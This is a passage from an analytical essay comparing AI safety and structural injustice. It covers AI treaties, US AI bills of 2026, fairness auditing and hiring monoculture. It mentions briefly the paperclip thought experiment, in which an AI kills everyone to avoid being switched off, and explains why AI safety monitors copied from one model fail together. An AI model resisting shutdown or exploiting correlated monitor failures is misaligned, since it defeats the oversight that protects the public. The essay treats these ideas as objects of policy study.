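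Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention the Montreal Protocol only in passing, but it meets their conditions well. The ozone hole was a common problem for governments, and the treaty's list of named chemicals with deadlines gave them a clear line. Countries report what they produce, and scientists can check those reports by measuring the gases in the air. In 2018, these measurements showed that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and researchers later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Members also agreed to restrict trade in CFCs with countries that hadn't joined, which made staying out expensive.

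AI is a harder case, partly because CFCs had replacements. DuPont, the largest producer, came to support international limits, and big chemical companies could expect to sell the substitutes. American officials also had estimates that cutting CFCs would be worth the cost to the United States even if no other country did the same, largely because of the skin cancers it would prevent. The largest economy therefore never faced a prisoner's dilemma. CFCs were also easier to monitor, because air samples can detect them but can't reveal that a company has trained a dangerous model. Counting advanced chips might partly make up for the lack of such a test.

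Some leaders also think that the country with the most advanced AI will dominate the world, which nobody thought about CFCs. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes how, in September 2026, the heads of all the major AI companies called for slower development and urgent federal legislation. President Trump responded, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A leader who believes that has little reason to look for mutual gains, whatever the true risk. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's remedy therefore depends on persuading governments that they share the danger, as well as on designing a good treaty.

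### Patching a structure or rebuilding it

A change that benefits everyone is harder to find in Sandy's city. In the bargaining game, the Reds would get 1 less under an equal split, so they would vote against a rule requiring it. Homeowners whose houses are valuable because homes are scarce may oppose new building for the same reason. Changing such a structure usually means taking something from people who want to keep it. This helps explain why theorists of structural injustice put more weight on redistribution, new institutions and political pressure than on agreement.

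Wolff contrasts patching a structure with rebuilding it. Suppose 120 families are looking for homes in a city with 100 flats. The city could patch the housing system by giving every family another $200 a month, but 20 families would still have no flat, and landlords might collect much of the money as higher rent. It could instead rebuild a small part of the system by changing its zoning rules and building 20 more flats, which would give every family somewhere to live.

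A patch can help sooner than rebuilding can. The flats may take five years, and a family facing eviction this month needs money now. A patch is also easier to reverse if it goes wrong. The new target for the US health-risk tool was a patch, but keeping the old target until every patient had equal access to care would have been perverse. The two approaches compete only when they need the same money or attention, or when a patch makes the underlying problem easier to ignore.

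Kasirzadeh worries about the last of these, and warns that fairness metrics lend themselves to "ethics washing", in which a small mathematical change passes for a moral solution. In Mandy's story, the pressure on the technology company might come from a local campaign for affordable housing. If so, the residents who wanted affordable homes would only have received a more equal opportunity to borrow.

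The alternative, "responsible algorithmic fairness", keeps the metrics but puts them inside a wider assessment of who has power and what causes the injustice. Kasirzadeh treats distributive and structural justice as complements. The few people with the power to choose a metric should first ask whether the system will add to a structural injustice, and compare a technical fix with other ways of dealing with the problem. In Mandy's city, that might mean comparing cheap loans with a contribution to new housing. A computer scientist also has duties as a citizen, and designing a fair algorithm does not fulfil them.

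Kasirzadeh also applies Young's four grounds of responsibility to the company, its owners and its staff, but does not expect goodwill to be enough. Young thought people who benefit from a structure usually need pressure before they change it. People in weak positions may be able to do little except organise and apply that pressure.

This approach gives clearer guidance on what to ask than on how to weigh the answers. An engineer cannot easily work out how much her employer has raised a city's rents, or how many fair loans would make up for the increase. Kasirzadeh accepts that the demands of structural justice need more precision and leaves the trade-offs to future work. The company would also be judging its own contribution to the problem, which it has an obvious interest in finding small. In practice, change would probably depend mostly on outside pressure.

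### Rules that protect the largest companies

Coordination can make a structural injustice worse if it leaves fewer people in control. Suppose a government requires approval for every advanced model, and the tests and paperwork cost $50 million. This adds 1% to the costs of a company that spends $5 billion on a model, but 50% to those of a laboratory with a budget of $100 million, which may give up. The public is safer from careless developers, but a handful of companies now make decisions that affect everyone. In Young's terms this is a form of domination, even if all of those companies behave well.

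People in AI safety reasonably reply that rules can be limited to the most powerful models, which small laboratories do not build. PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) describes an American draft of this kind, aimed mainly at developers of frontier models, the most advanced ones. An unregulated race also concentrates power, because the winner may end up far ahead of everyone else. A licence at least gives a government some control over that winner.

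However, a threshold protects small laboratories only until they try to catch up, and critics worry about the concentration of power among the largest ones. Licensing also gives power to officials, who could approve a friendly company's model and delay its rival's. Better safeguards would include published reasons for decisions, a right of appeal, competition law and taxes on unusually large profits. A government could adopt all of these and still require safety tests.

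The companies may also influence the rules that bind them. In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that the bill put the company's business interests ahead of safety and would arguably make it harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. Many AI safety advocates criticised the draft. A theorist of structural injustice would have expected the problem, since powerful groups often help to write the rules, but the objections here came from people worried about catastrophe.

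The Montreal Protocol suggests that coordination need not favour the strong. Poorer countries received an extra ten years to meet the original targets, and from 1990 richer countries paid into a fund to help poorer ones switch to other chemicals. These concessions were fair, since rich countries had released most of the CFCs, and they also gave large countries such as China and India a reason to join. Under an AI treaty, countries that agree not to build the most advanced systems could similarly receive a share in the benefits and a say in the rules. Otherwise, they would be accepting permanent dependence on the countries that do build them.

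### Can a "safe" system be unjust?

Deepak P. (2024), in *AI Safety*, makes a different objection, that a narrow idea of safety can give harmful systems a respectable label. He starts with a job applicant whom an AI system rejects for reasons that correlate with her gender or race. The software may have no bugs, and no one has hacked it. She cannot easily complain, because she has to prove discrimination and the system gives her no explanation. This system would count as safe if safety meant only that nothing visibly goes wrong.

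Deepak P. therefore wants openness about a system's code and training data, the objectives its developers gave it, and the reasons for each decision. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required developers to share safety results with the government, but this would not have helped the applicant. Deepak P. fears that developers will choose secrecy because it is cheaper and less embarrassing, and that racist policing software or systems that set poor wages for gig workers could then pass as "safe AI".

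Some of his evidence is weak. He thinks enthusiasm for AI safety pushed the European Union's AI Act away from protecting people, citing differences between a 2021 draft and a press release from December 2023. But the press release also promised respect for fundamental rights and democracy, and the final Act classes many hiring systems as high-risk. He acknowledges that the British government's paper on its AI Safety Institute warned about unaccountable power in the hands of a few, but complains that the institute's practical plans hardly addressed it.

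He also calls the applicant's rejection a case of "misalignment", a central idea in AI safety. The broad idea of safety therefore already covers her case, and the dispute is mainly about what official bodies decide to test.

A bill before the US Congress shows how narrow such a decision can be. The July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act, published by the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage. The harm must come from a single incident involving one of several listed dangers, such as help with a chemical or biological weapon. A medical tool that led to one avoidable death in each of 200 hospitals would cause four times the threshold number of deaths but still fall outside the definition. Sponsors have since revised the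 bill, but the example supports Deepak P.'s concern about what a safety check leaves out.

A safety researcher could answer that a test for one danger does not have to cover all the others. A car's crash rating, for example, does not cover whether the factory paid fair wages. Narrow tests are also easier to agree on, and the Montreal negotiators might have achieved much less if they had tried to settle every injustice in the chemical industry. Governments can ask other agencies to deal with discrimination.

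This answer works as long as those other agencies exist, they have the information they need, and nobody oversells the certificate. A company could advertise a model as "government-approved" and let customers assume that someone had checked it for bias. Regulators could reduce that risk by listing which dangers they did and did not test for.

### What fairness tests leave out

The opposite mistake is to fix each system's treatment of different groups and ignore the competition between developers. Five companies could all meet the strictest fairness metrics, and each could still release a model too early because it expects the others to. A model can also give equally good advice to people of every race and still be able to help any of them build a weapon.

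Zwetsloot and Dafoe treat accidental bias as a problem one company can deal with, but they may underestimate how often it also needs coordination. A careful audit takes time, so a company may lose customers if it does one and its competitors don't. In the health-risk case, a vendor that stopped predicting cost could have looked worse by the industry's standard. If hospitals and professional bodies had changed that standard for every vendor, no vendor would have had to take that risk alone.

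So coordination is sometimes a remedy for structural injustice as well. It works in this case because the vendors lose little when they all change together. They would find it much harder to agree on a remedy that cost them profits year after year, and patients might then have to organise against the industry.

### The 2026 US bills

Recent proposals in the US Congress would write some of these remedies into law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three, none of which is law yet. SAFE is a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, its only Republican sponsor. MONITOR is a bill by Senator Adam Schiff, and FRONTIER is a revised bill by Representative Lori Trahan.

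MONITOR, SAFE and FRONTIER would all set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. MONITOR would require approval before release. SAFE would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make models meet government safety standards. FRONTIER has no binding federal standards and, like MONITOR, relies on independent organisations to do the checking.

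| Provision | Bills | Effect on a race | Effect on structural injustice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release, or power to block it | All three, in different forms | Competitors gain less by skipping safety work | Small, unless the tests cover it |
| Liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties | SAFE | Carelessness costs every developer more | Helps people who can trace their harm to a model |
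| Limits on the growth of capabilities | SAFE | Slows the race directly | None directly |
| Required human oversight | SAFE | Can prevent fully automated AI research | None directly |
| Room for stronger state laws | All three | States can add safety rules | States can add protections in areas such as hiring and lending |

Pre-release approval mostly addresses the safety diagnosis, because it applies to every competitor. Schiff gave this reason for legislation before he introduced MONITOR. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), he called independent monitors inside AI companies a promising idea, but wanted the law to require them of all companies. FRONTIER does less to relieve competitive pressure, because companies without binding standards can still compete by setting themselves easier standards.

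Approval can also miss structural problems. An evaluator who tests one model at a time can find a flaw in that model, but may miss what happens when thousands of individually sound systems interact. And if approval applies only to release, a company can use an unapproved model internally to speed up research. SAFE addresses this by also requiring tests before internal use.

Liability only partly fits either diagnosis. It requires a responsible party, which Young thought people often could not find in cases of structural injustice. But it can also change incentives for a whole industry. Suppose a $10 million test would cut the chance of a $1 billion accident from 3% to 1%. The test prevents $20 million of expected harm, but a company that would not have to pay for the accident saves money by skipping it. Liability makes the test worth buying, both for that company and for its competitors.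 The threat of being sued stops working when the damage would far exceed what a company could pay, and the worst catastrophes may leave nobody to sue.

It would also do little for Mandy. Her loan software did what its owner intended, and her rent rose because of many decisions that no model made. A patient who missed out on a nurse because of a biased score would have to show that the score made her sicker. Obermeyer and colleagues measured the bias across thousands of patients, but their results would not prove what happened to any one of them.

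The limits on capabilities are the clearest response to a race. According to Hashim and colleagues, SAFE is the first bill to deal directly with pacing and with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. It would let the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) make companies set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on what they put into developing frontier models. CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight, which would in effect ban fully automated AI research. A company that delayed voluntarily might lose ground to American rivals, but one that slowed down under these rules would not.

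FRONTIER has moved in the same direction. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) notes that FRONTIER's November revision added recursive self-improvement as a category of catastrophic risk. But apart from emergency powers to halt a model, most of SAFE's measures would take effect only after 18 months. If developers automate their research before then, the limits may arrive after the period when they would matter most.

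Of the three, SAFE comes closest to addressing structural injustice, because it leaves room for state laws. Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) quotes Jacobs calling SAFE "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states. A state could therefore require audits of hiring software or give rejected applicants a right to an explanation. But these protections would depend on each state choosing to act, and someone in Sandy's position may live in one that does not.

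None of the provisions that Hashim and colleagues describe would redistribute income from AI or give tenants, patients and workers a say in how others use it. The provisions are aimed at developers, but banks, landlords, hospitals and employers make many of the decisions that harm people in Sandy's or Mandy's position. Congress considers some of these subjects separately. The law firm Steptoe's August 2026 tracker of federal AI legislation has one category for restrictions on developers and deployers, and another for hiring, AI at work and jobs lost to technology (Steptoe, 2026). Separate laws could work well, but passing a strong safety bill would not make the others more likely to pass.

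The three bills' main provisions also do little about the international race, because American regulators cannot approve or slow down a model that a foreign company builds and uses abroad. A smaller proposal, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would collect some of the information that an agreement between countries would need. The Office of Rep. Whitesides presents it as a response to the AI company employees who asked for an international effort to pace development. CAISI would track how much AI research is done by AI systems, and federal evaluators could ask developers for their internal figures, though a rival government would still have to decide whether to believe those figures.

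## Can one case be both a structural injustice and a structural risk?

Suppose Sandy loses her job at the mall and applies to ten employers, all of which screen applicants with software from the same vendor. If the software ranks her low, all ten may reject her for the same reason. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, meaning that many decision-makers rely on the same model or tool, so their errors coincide. The comparison is with farming, where one disease can ruin a region's harvest if every field has the same crop. Hiring is a good test of the distinction between structural injustice and structural risk because researchers have studied monoculture there both as a trap for employers and as unfair to applicants.

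### How a better tool can leave every employer worse off

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, imagine two employers that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each can rank the candidates itself or use a shared tool that ranks them more accurately. The employers hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked available candidate on its list. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under certain conditions, the tool can be accurate enough that each employer does better by using it, whatever the other does, yet both would do better if neither used it.

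This is because a second opinion has some value. If both employers use the tool, the one that hires second has to take the tool's next choice, and nothing corrects a mistake in the list. If they rank candidates separately, the second employer makes a fresh judgement. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a committee with two posts to fill. After hiring its favourite, the committee can hire the runner-up or meet again to re-rank the remaining candidates, and under one of their conditions it should meet again.

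An invented example uses one of their models, in which each pair of candidates in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by a fixed factor. The factor is 0.5 for an employer's own ranking and 0.46 for the tool's. Three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to either employer. An employer ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the tool does so 60% of the time. The table gives the average value of the person each employer hires, with the first employer's result first.

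| | Rival ranks candidates itself | Rival uses the shared tool |
|---|---|---|
| First employer ranks candidates itself | 6.21, 6.21 | 6.14, 6.38 |
| First employer uses the shared tool | 6.38, 6.14 | 6.18, 6.18 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the race between two AI developers. Both employers choose to use the tool and get 6.18 each, although each would get 6.21 if neither used it.

For employers, the trap looks real but mild. The loss here is about half of 1%, and in one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples it is about 4%. In another common model of ranking, sharing a tool makes no difference, and a tool that is much more accurate than the employers leaves them all better off. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), which calculates how large the loss can get in a related hiring market, concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare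 in that market.

"Social welfare" in Kleinberg and Raghavan's title means the total value of the new staff to the employers. Two people get jobs in every cell of the table, and the calculation leaves out what happens to the third person. Kleinberg and Raghavan describe the harm to applicants who are locked out as a significant but separate concern.

### Rejection by every employer

In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) start from those applicants and argue that one arbitrary rejection usually wrongs nobody. A manager who interviews only people with purple shoelaces is using a silly criterion, but the next manager will use a different one. The moral problem begins when one arbitrary criterion decides the outcome across a whole sector, so that a qualified person loses a wide range of opportunities for no good reason.

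Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call this outcome homogenisation, meaning the extent to which the same people or groups get a bad result from every decision-maker. They measure it with a ratio:

homogenisation = share of people who fail everywhere / share expected if the decisions were independent

A result of 1 means that people fail everywhere no more often than chance would predict. Suppose ten employers each reject 30% of applicants. If their decisions are independent, the share whom all ten reject is:

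0.3¹⁰ = 0.0000059, or about 6 in a million

If all ten use one tool that gives one verdict, the share is 0.3, or 300,000 in a million. The ratio is about 50,000.

Each employer still rejects 30% of applicants, so a regulator who audits employers one at a time would find no difference. Fairness metrics could miss the difference too. Creel and Hellman point out that a tool can treat every protected group equally by the usual measures and still keep misjudging the same individuals.

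To explain why this is wrong, Bommasani and colleagues draw on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who thinks people in a just society must be able to relate to each other as equals. A person can still do that after missing out on one job, but perhaps not after every employer, lender or college turns them away. Bommasani and colleagues add that no single organisation is responsible for homogenisation, and that one organisation acting alone cannot always fix it. The first point is roughly the mark of structural injustice, and the second is roughly the mark of structural risk.

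The case of the ten employers complicates the second of these claims. If just one of them stops using the shared tool and judges independently, the share of applicants whom all ten reject falls from 30% to 9% (0.3 × 0.3). By that measure, one employer can prevent most of the harm. But it has a limited number of jobs to offer, and in the earlier example an employer that was the only one to give up the tool did slightly worse. The vendor has more power, since it could add randomness to its verdicts, as Creel and Hellman propose. It might then lose customers to a vendor that did not.

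### How often do errors coincide?

Real tools fall somewhere between independent and identical. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 language models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, which probably explains part of the overlap. But more accurate models shared wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies, so buying from separate vendors may give employers less variety than they expect.

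*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) finds something similar for rough numerical estimates. Across 105 pairs of small models, the correlation between their errors on the same questions averaged 0.83, or about 0.65 on measures less sensitive to extreme cases. Averaging several such models' answers therefore removes much less error than averaging independent guesses would.

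Kim and colleagues also had 20 language models rate 60 résumés for 30 jobs, and simulated employers that each interviewed the top-rated quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰). When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants may have been rightly excluded because their résumés were a poor match for the job.

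The best evidence from real hiring comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026). They obtained 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022, all screened by the vendor pymetrics. Applicants played online games that were supposed to measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. Pymetrics kept the results for 330 days and reused them when the same person applied for another job. Applicants its software did not recommend were unlikely to reach a human recruiter.

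| Positions applied for | Rejected from all of them | Rough expectation if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10% | 3% |
| 10 | 4% | 0.02% |

The last column assumes that every position turned down the average 42% of applicants. Bommasani and colleagues made a more careful comparison using each position's own rejection rate, and again found that more people were rejected everywhere they applied than chance would predict. They also ran 939 applicants through 495 of the vendor's models, and every applicant passed at least 52 of them. But to be 99.9% sure of at least one recommendation, applicants who kept to positions connected with their earlier choices would need about 25 applications, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

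Pymetrics also recommended Black applicants less often than white applicants, at 52.5% versus 58.3% overall, a ratio of 0.90. American regulators usually look for a ratio below 0.8, so the overall figure would not raise concern. But when Bommasani and colleagues tested positions separately, 10.6% of them fell below that threshold for Black applicants by a statistically significant margin, and these positions received 26% of Black applicants' applications. For Asian applicants, 5.3% of positions did so, and these received 15% of Asian applicants' applications. Because these results concern individual positions, they do not show which groups are rejected everywhere they apply. The disparities would be troubling even if every employer had its own vendor.

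The study's weak point is that it doesn't measure the applicants' ability. Less able people will fail more often under any system, so some of the overlap may reflect ability. Bommasani and colleagues compare their results with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies, where rejections coincided no more often than they would by chance. But the experimenters deliberately made those applications about equally appealing, which removed the differences in ability that real applicants have, so the comparison can't show how much of the overlap comes from the shared vendor.

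### Does monoculture put more people out of work?

Raghavan has since become one of the theory's main critics. The strongest objection in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) is that a fixed number of jobs leaves a fixed number of people without one. If a million people apply for 600,000 jobs, 400,000 will not get one, whether employers use one screening tool or a thousand. If all employers share a tool that screens out 30% of applicants, 300,000 people never reach a recruiter. Replacing it with ten independent tools would let almost everyone reach at least one recruiter, but it would not add any jobs.

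Monoculture can still change who is left out, and Hedden and Raghavan show that it can either raise or lower the risk of excluding a whole group. If every available tool is extremely biased against some group, using a single tool is certain to shut one group out, while a mixture might not. If no tool has such a bias, a single tool cannot shut out a whole group, but a mixture could by bad luck. A single ranking is also easier to inspect and correct, and it may be easier to challenge in court. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) mentions a June 2026 ruling that the software company Workday must face class-action claims of discrimination, which gives applicants to many employers one company to sue.

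Some applicants may benefit from monoculture. In the simulated job market of Kim and colleagues, people who sent 30 applications were about seven times as likely to find work as people who sent one when employers chose at random, but only about twice as likely when employers shared one model. The smaller gap helps anyone who has little time to apply, such as a single mother with a long commute.

Creel has argued that applicants have had a chance at a job only if a human recruiter considers them. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a sports team that misses the play-offs still had a chance when the season began. The analogy works less well for pymetrics, because a team plays every match afresh, whereas one set of an applicant's game results could be reused for 330 days.

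Hedden and Raghavan's objection shows that monoculture need not put more people out of work, but it leaves open whether the same people will be out of work year after year. They doubt that too, since a decent tool would consider new qualifications and experience, and a varied set of tools might also keep rejecting the same person. The answer depends on the tools, and nobody has yet followed rejected applicants long enough to settle the question. Employers also have a reason to look further down the list if they all interview the same top scorers. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) studies whether that would reduce the overlap.

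### What each tradition notices

People in AI safety worry about monoculture mainly because it can defeat safeguards. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) explains that layered defences work only if their parts fail under different conditions. Suppose three AI monitors each miss 10% of dangerous actions. Together they miss 0.1% if their errors are independent, but 10% if they are copies of one model. The arithmetic is the same as for the ten employers, but here a failure could hurt anyone.

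| | Structural injustice | Structural risk |
|---|---|---|
| Who loses | Applicants whom every employer rejects | Employers, or anyone whom a safeguard should protect |
| Compared with | Fair access to work | The results of independent decisions |
| Warning sign | The same people keep failing | Different models make the same mistakes |
| Easily missed | Losses that fall on everyone | Who is excluded, and what they could fairly expect |

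Hiring monoculture can therefore be both a structural injustice and a structural risk, but fixing one would not necessarily fix the other. If the shared tool became almost perfect at predicting performance, the employers' loss would disappear, but every employer using the tool would still reject the people it ranked lowest. If the vendor added randomness, more applicants would be considered, but employers might hire slightly worse staff.

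The case is also hard to fit to Young's definition, which requires a threat to a large group. Tenants in Sandy's position share a situation before they meet any landlord, but job applicants with slow reactions in an online game may share none until many employers adopt a tool that penalises slow reactions. The monoculture then creates the disadvantaged position, and the people in it might never find each other.

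### Can small harms add up to a catastrophe?

Hiring links the two ideas only loosely, because the employers' loss is nowhere near catastrophic. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, makes a more ambitious connection. Most accounts of existential risk from AI are "decisive", in that a very powerful system causes one sudden disaster. In a well-known thought experiment, a superintelligent AI with the goal of making paperclips kills everyone so that nobody can switch it off. Kasirzadeh sets beside this an "accumulative" hypothesis, with roughly these steps:

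1. AI causes many separate social harms, such as manipulation, discrimination, mass surveillance and lost jobs.
2. The harms interact, and each can make others worse.
3. Together they weaken the institutions, markets and trust that help a society recover from trouble.
4. A fairly small shock arrives, which a healthier society would have survived.
5. Failures spread from one weakened system to the next, until civilisation collapses and cannot recover.

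For example, people who have lost their jobs to software and no longer trust the news might panic after a cyberattack on the banks, whereas calmer people would wait a week for repairs.

Step 5 is as bad as a sudden takeover, but reaching it requires neither superintelligence nor an AI with hostile goals. It also differs from gradual disempowerment, in which people could lose their influence without any shock or collapse. Biased software could be one of the causes of extinction on Kasirzadeh's view, while on the decisive view it has little to do with extinction.

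The hypothesis describes a possible route but gives no estimate of how likely it is. Kasirzadeh also leaves others to determine where the critical thresholds lie, so nobody can yet use the hypothesis to work out how close a society is to collapse or which harm has contributed most.

### The missing resistance

The philosopher Petr Jedlička criticises this hypothesis and gradual disempowerment in *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026). Jedlička welcomes the attention to society but thinks both accounts contain too little about how societies work. They include feedback that makes harm worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down. People notice what is happening to them, argue about it and organise. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on AI. Countries also differ, and the European Union's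 stronger protection for workers may help it absorb job losses that would cause turmoil elsewhere.

Suppose a society can survive a shock of up to 100 units, and AI lowers that limit by 10 a year. After six years the limit is 40, and a shock of 50 destroys the society. If people repair 8 of every 10 units lost, the limit after six years is 88, and the same shock does no lasting damage. The accumulative hypothesis therefore needs evidence of harm and evidence that the harm outpaces repair.

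A defender could reply that resistance also has to succeed. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-equipped security forces to make revolt harder. Resistance can itself do damage. Jedlička imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the technology, and radicals who have lost theirs to it. Such a conflict could easily be the shock in Kasirzadeh's fourth step. Jedlička's term "social singularity" refers to an abrupt social upheaval that people cause because they expect very advanced AI, perhaps before it exists.

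So the critique weakens the claim that society would move steadily towards disaster more than the claim that disaster is possible. It also makes prediction harder, because the outcome would depend on strikes, elections and rumours as well as on what AI can do.

### Injustice as a cause of catastrophe

If the accumulative hypothesis is even partly right, someone who cares only about preventing human extinction has a reason to care about present harms. Most companies' safety frameworks have no trigger for discrimination, which would be a gap by their own standards. Safety researchers would also gain something they can observe and measure, unlike a future takeover. Bommasani and colleagues, for example, could count how many applicants failed everywhere. But if every social problem came to be called an existential risk, the label would no longer help anyone set priorities. To avoid that, researchers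 would need to show which harms weaken a society's ability to recover.

Kasirzadeh offers the hypothesis as a way to reconcile two views of AI risk, and does not say that injustice matters only because it might lead to collapse. But a safety organisation could easily adopt it in that form. Suppose AI puts 10,000 lorry drivers out of work, while hiring software keeps 10,000 disabled people, scattered across the country, from getting jobs. The drivers can block motorways, but the disabled applicants may not even know about each other. An organisation that cared only about stability would help the drivers first and give almost no weight to injustices that people bear quietly.

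The remedies could also go wrong. The easiest way to prevent unrest may be to watch the people most likely to protest, or to pay off their leaders. Either could keep a society stable while making it less just. If Jedlička is right that societies often repair themselves, the safety argument for helping excluded people becomes weaker, even though those people are no better off.

An applicant whom every employer rejects for an arbitrary reason has a complaint today, whether or not her rejection makes a collapse more likely. A government choosing between two rules for hiring software can weigh that complaint first, then consider how each rule might affect the country's stability.
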